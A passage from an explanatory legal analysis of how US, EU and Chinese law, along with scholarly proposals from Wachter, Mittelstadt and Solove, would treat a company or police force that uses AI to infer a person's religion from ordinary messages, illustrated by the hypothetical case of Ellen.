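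After the attacks of September 2001, New York's police watched mosques, Muslim student groups and Muslim-owned shops in New Jersey. A federal appeals court ruled in *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015) that people whom the police had singled out by religion could sue for discrimination, and the city later settled. If a police force used a model to pick out Muslims, the people it picked out could rely on that decision. A force that searched everyone's posts for "extremism" and mostly flagged Muslims would be harder to sue, because the people suing would have to show that it intended to discriminate.

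The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closer to banning the label itself, because it forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include practising a religion. But it protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it does not cover city or state police. It also exempts records relevant to authorised law enforcement, an exception that covers many of the agencies most likely to want such records.

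Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) proposes that Congress go further and bar every law enforcement agency that receives federal money from using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech. It points out that the targets have come from more than one side of politics. In 2021 the US Postal Service used AI tools to follow posts on Parler and Telegram about protests against lockdowns. The proposed ban would cover this kind of mass monitoring, but apparently not a police force that profiled Ellen alone.

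### Police and intelligence services in Europe

The GDPR does not apply to police who process data to prevent or investigate crime. A separate EU directive lets them process special-category data only where "strictly necessary" and with safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, unless it protects someone's vital interests or the person the data describe has manifestly made them public. The directive bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on these data.

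Ellen's public post would therefore raise the same question for the police as for the company. Even if the police could show that she had made her religion public, they would still have to explain why they needed that information. Labelling everyone in a town by religion would be very hard to justify as strictly necessary.

National security is largely outside EU data protection law, because the EU treaties leave it to the member states. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including those used by private contractors. Intelligence services must still comply with national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British police had violated an elderly protester's right to privacy by keeping records of his attendance at demonstrations.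 He had protested in public, but the records concerned his political opinions, which deserved special protection. Ellen could use that reasoning if she ever learned that a file on her existed.

Paleka and colleagues warn that without legal limits, AI agents give governments unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. Europe has such limits, but they are weakest for agencies that work in secret.

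### Religious data in Chinese law

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, lists religious belief as sensitive information. The list also includes health and "specific identities", but it doesn't name political opinion or ethnicity. Article 28 allows companies to process sensitive information only for a specific purpose, with sufficient need and strict protective measures. Article 29 requires the person's separate consent.

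As in Europe, the rules are more complicated for public posts. Chinese law lets companies process information that people have disclosed themselves, within a reasonable scope and unless the person refuses, but requires consent if the processing would have a major effect on the person's rights. The law does not specify whether someone who discloses a cue has also disclosed the religion it points to. A label such as Ellen's could easily have a major effect on her rights, so the law as written would probably require a Chinese company to get her consent.

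The same law applies to state bodies, but under different conditions. They don't need consent for processing that is within their powers and necessary to perform their legal duties. They must inform the person unless the law requires secrecy or telling the person would obstruct their work. Police could invoke that exception in almost any investigation. If a state body breaks the rules, a higher authority orders it to correct its conduct, whereas a company can be fined up to 5% of its annual turnover.

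China's constitution protects only "normal" religious activities, and since March 2022 organisations have needed a licence to provide religious information online. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a company that had lawfully labelled its customers by religion might have to hand over the labels. Legal limits on state bodies did not prevent any of the Chinese surveillance projects described earlier, and someone on a police list has little chance of enforcing those limits in court.

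### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European data protection law protects people too little against inferences, because it gives them weaker rights over what companies conclude about them than over the data they supply. Challenging an assessment is much harder than correcting a misspelt address, partly because the Court of Justice has often left the quality of assessments and decisions to other areas of law.

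Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences, which invade people's privacy or damage their reputation, or which are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for it
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

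People could then challenge an inference that they considered unreasonable.

The company would have trouble justifying Ellen's label. It would have to explain why remarks about lunch are an acceptable basis for recording someone's faith. It could hardly show that its method was reliable, since most people in the invented town who mentioned both cues were not Muslim. It could not rely on published research either, because so few studies measure how well models infer religion from ordinary writing.

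The proposal would add only limited protection for religion, because Article 9 already bans labelling people by religion in most cases. It would help more with traits outside the special categories, such as age or income, and where someone had consented to profiling without expecting a careless guess. The reliability test also creates a problem, because a company can show that it infers religion accurately only by checking its inferences against people whose religion it already knows. A highly accurate list of Muslims would pass that test while being more dangerous than an inaccurate one, so protection would depend heavily on how strictly courts applied the other two tests.

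### Regulating harm instead

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that laws should stop giving special protection to certain kinds of data and should instead regulate how people use data, based on the harm and risk involved. One of his main reasons is that sensitive traits can be inferred from ordinary data. If a model can infer religion from lunch plans, then lunch plans are sensitive data, and so is nearly everything else. The law must then either cover almost all data or draw arbitrary lines. People can also use ordinary data to do serious harm, as when a violent ex-partner obtains someone's address.

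Ellen's message supports the first part of Solove's argument, because no sensible law would require her workplace's chat software to treat every message about lunch as a record of religious belief. His approach also separates uses that Article 9 treats alike. An employer who cuts Ellen's hours because of the label harms her, but a food shop that shows her its Ramadan opening times probably doesn't, unless she shares a screen with someone who must not know her religion.

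The difficulty is that the harm may come long after the guess. If the company only stores the label, Ellen has lost nothing yet, but the company could sell the list, a thief could copy it or a future government could demand it. If her hours do fall, she may never learn why. Solove argues that the law should consider risk as well as past harm, and a list of named people with their religions is risky. But a regulator who followed that reasoning would restrict such lists in advance, much as Article 9 does.

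His argument is therefore more persuasive about Ellen's message than about her label. The law could exempt ordinary text from the strict rules until someone infers a protected trait from it and links the trait to an identifiable person. The European authorities' guidelines already tend toward this approach, although the Court's wording is broader.

Such a rule must also allow useful work, such as the audits for racial bias discussed earlier. The GDPR has an exception for research with safeguards, and the AI Act lets developers process special-category data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. An auditor who needs only totals could delete each label after counting it, but the company that labelled Ellen couldn't, because its customers are paying for the names.
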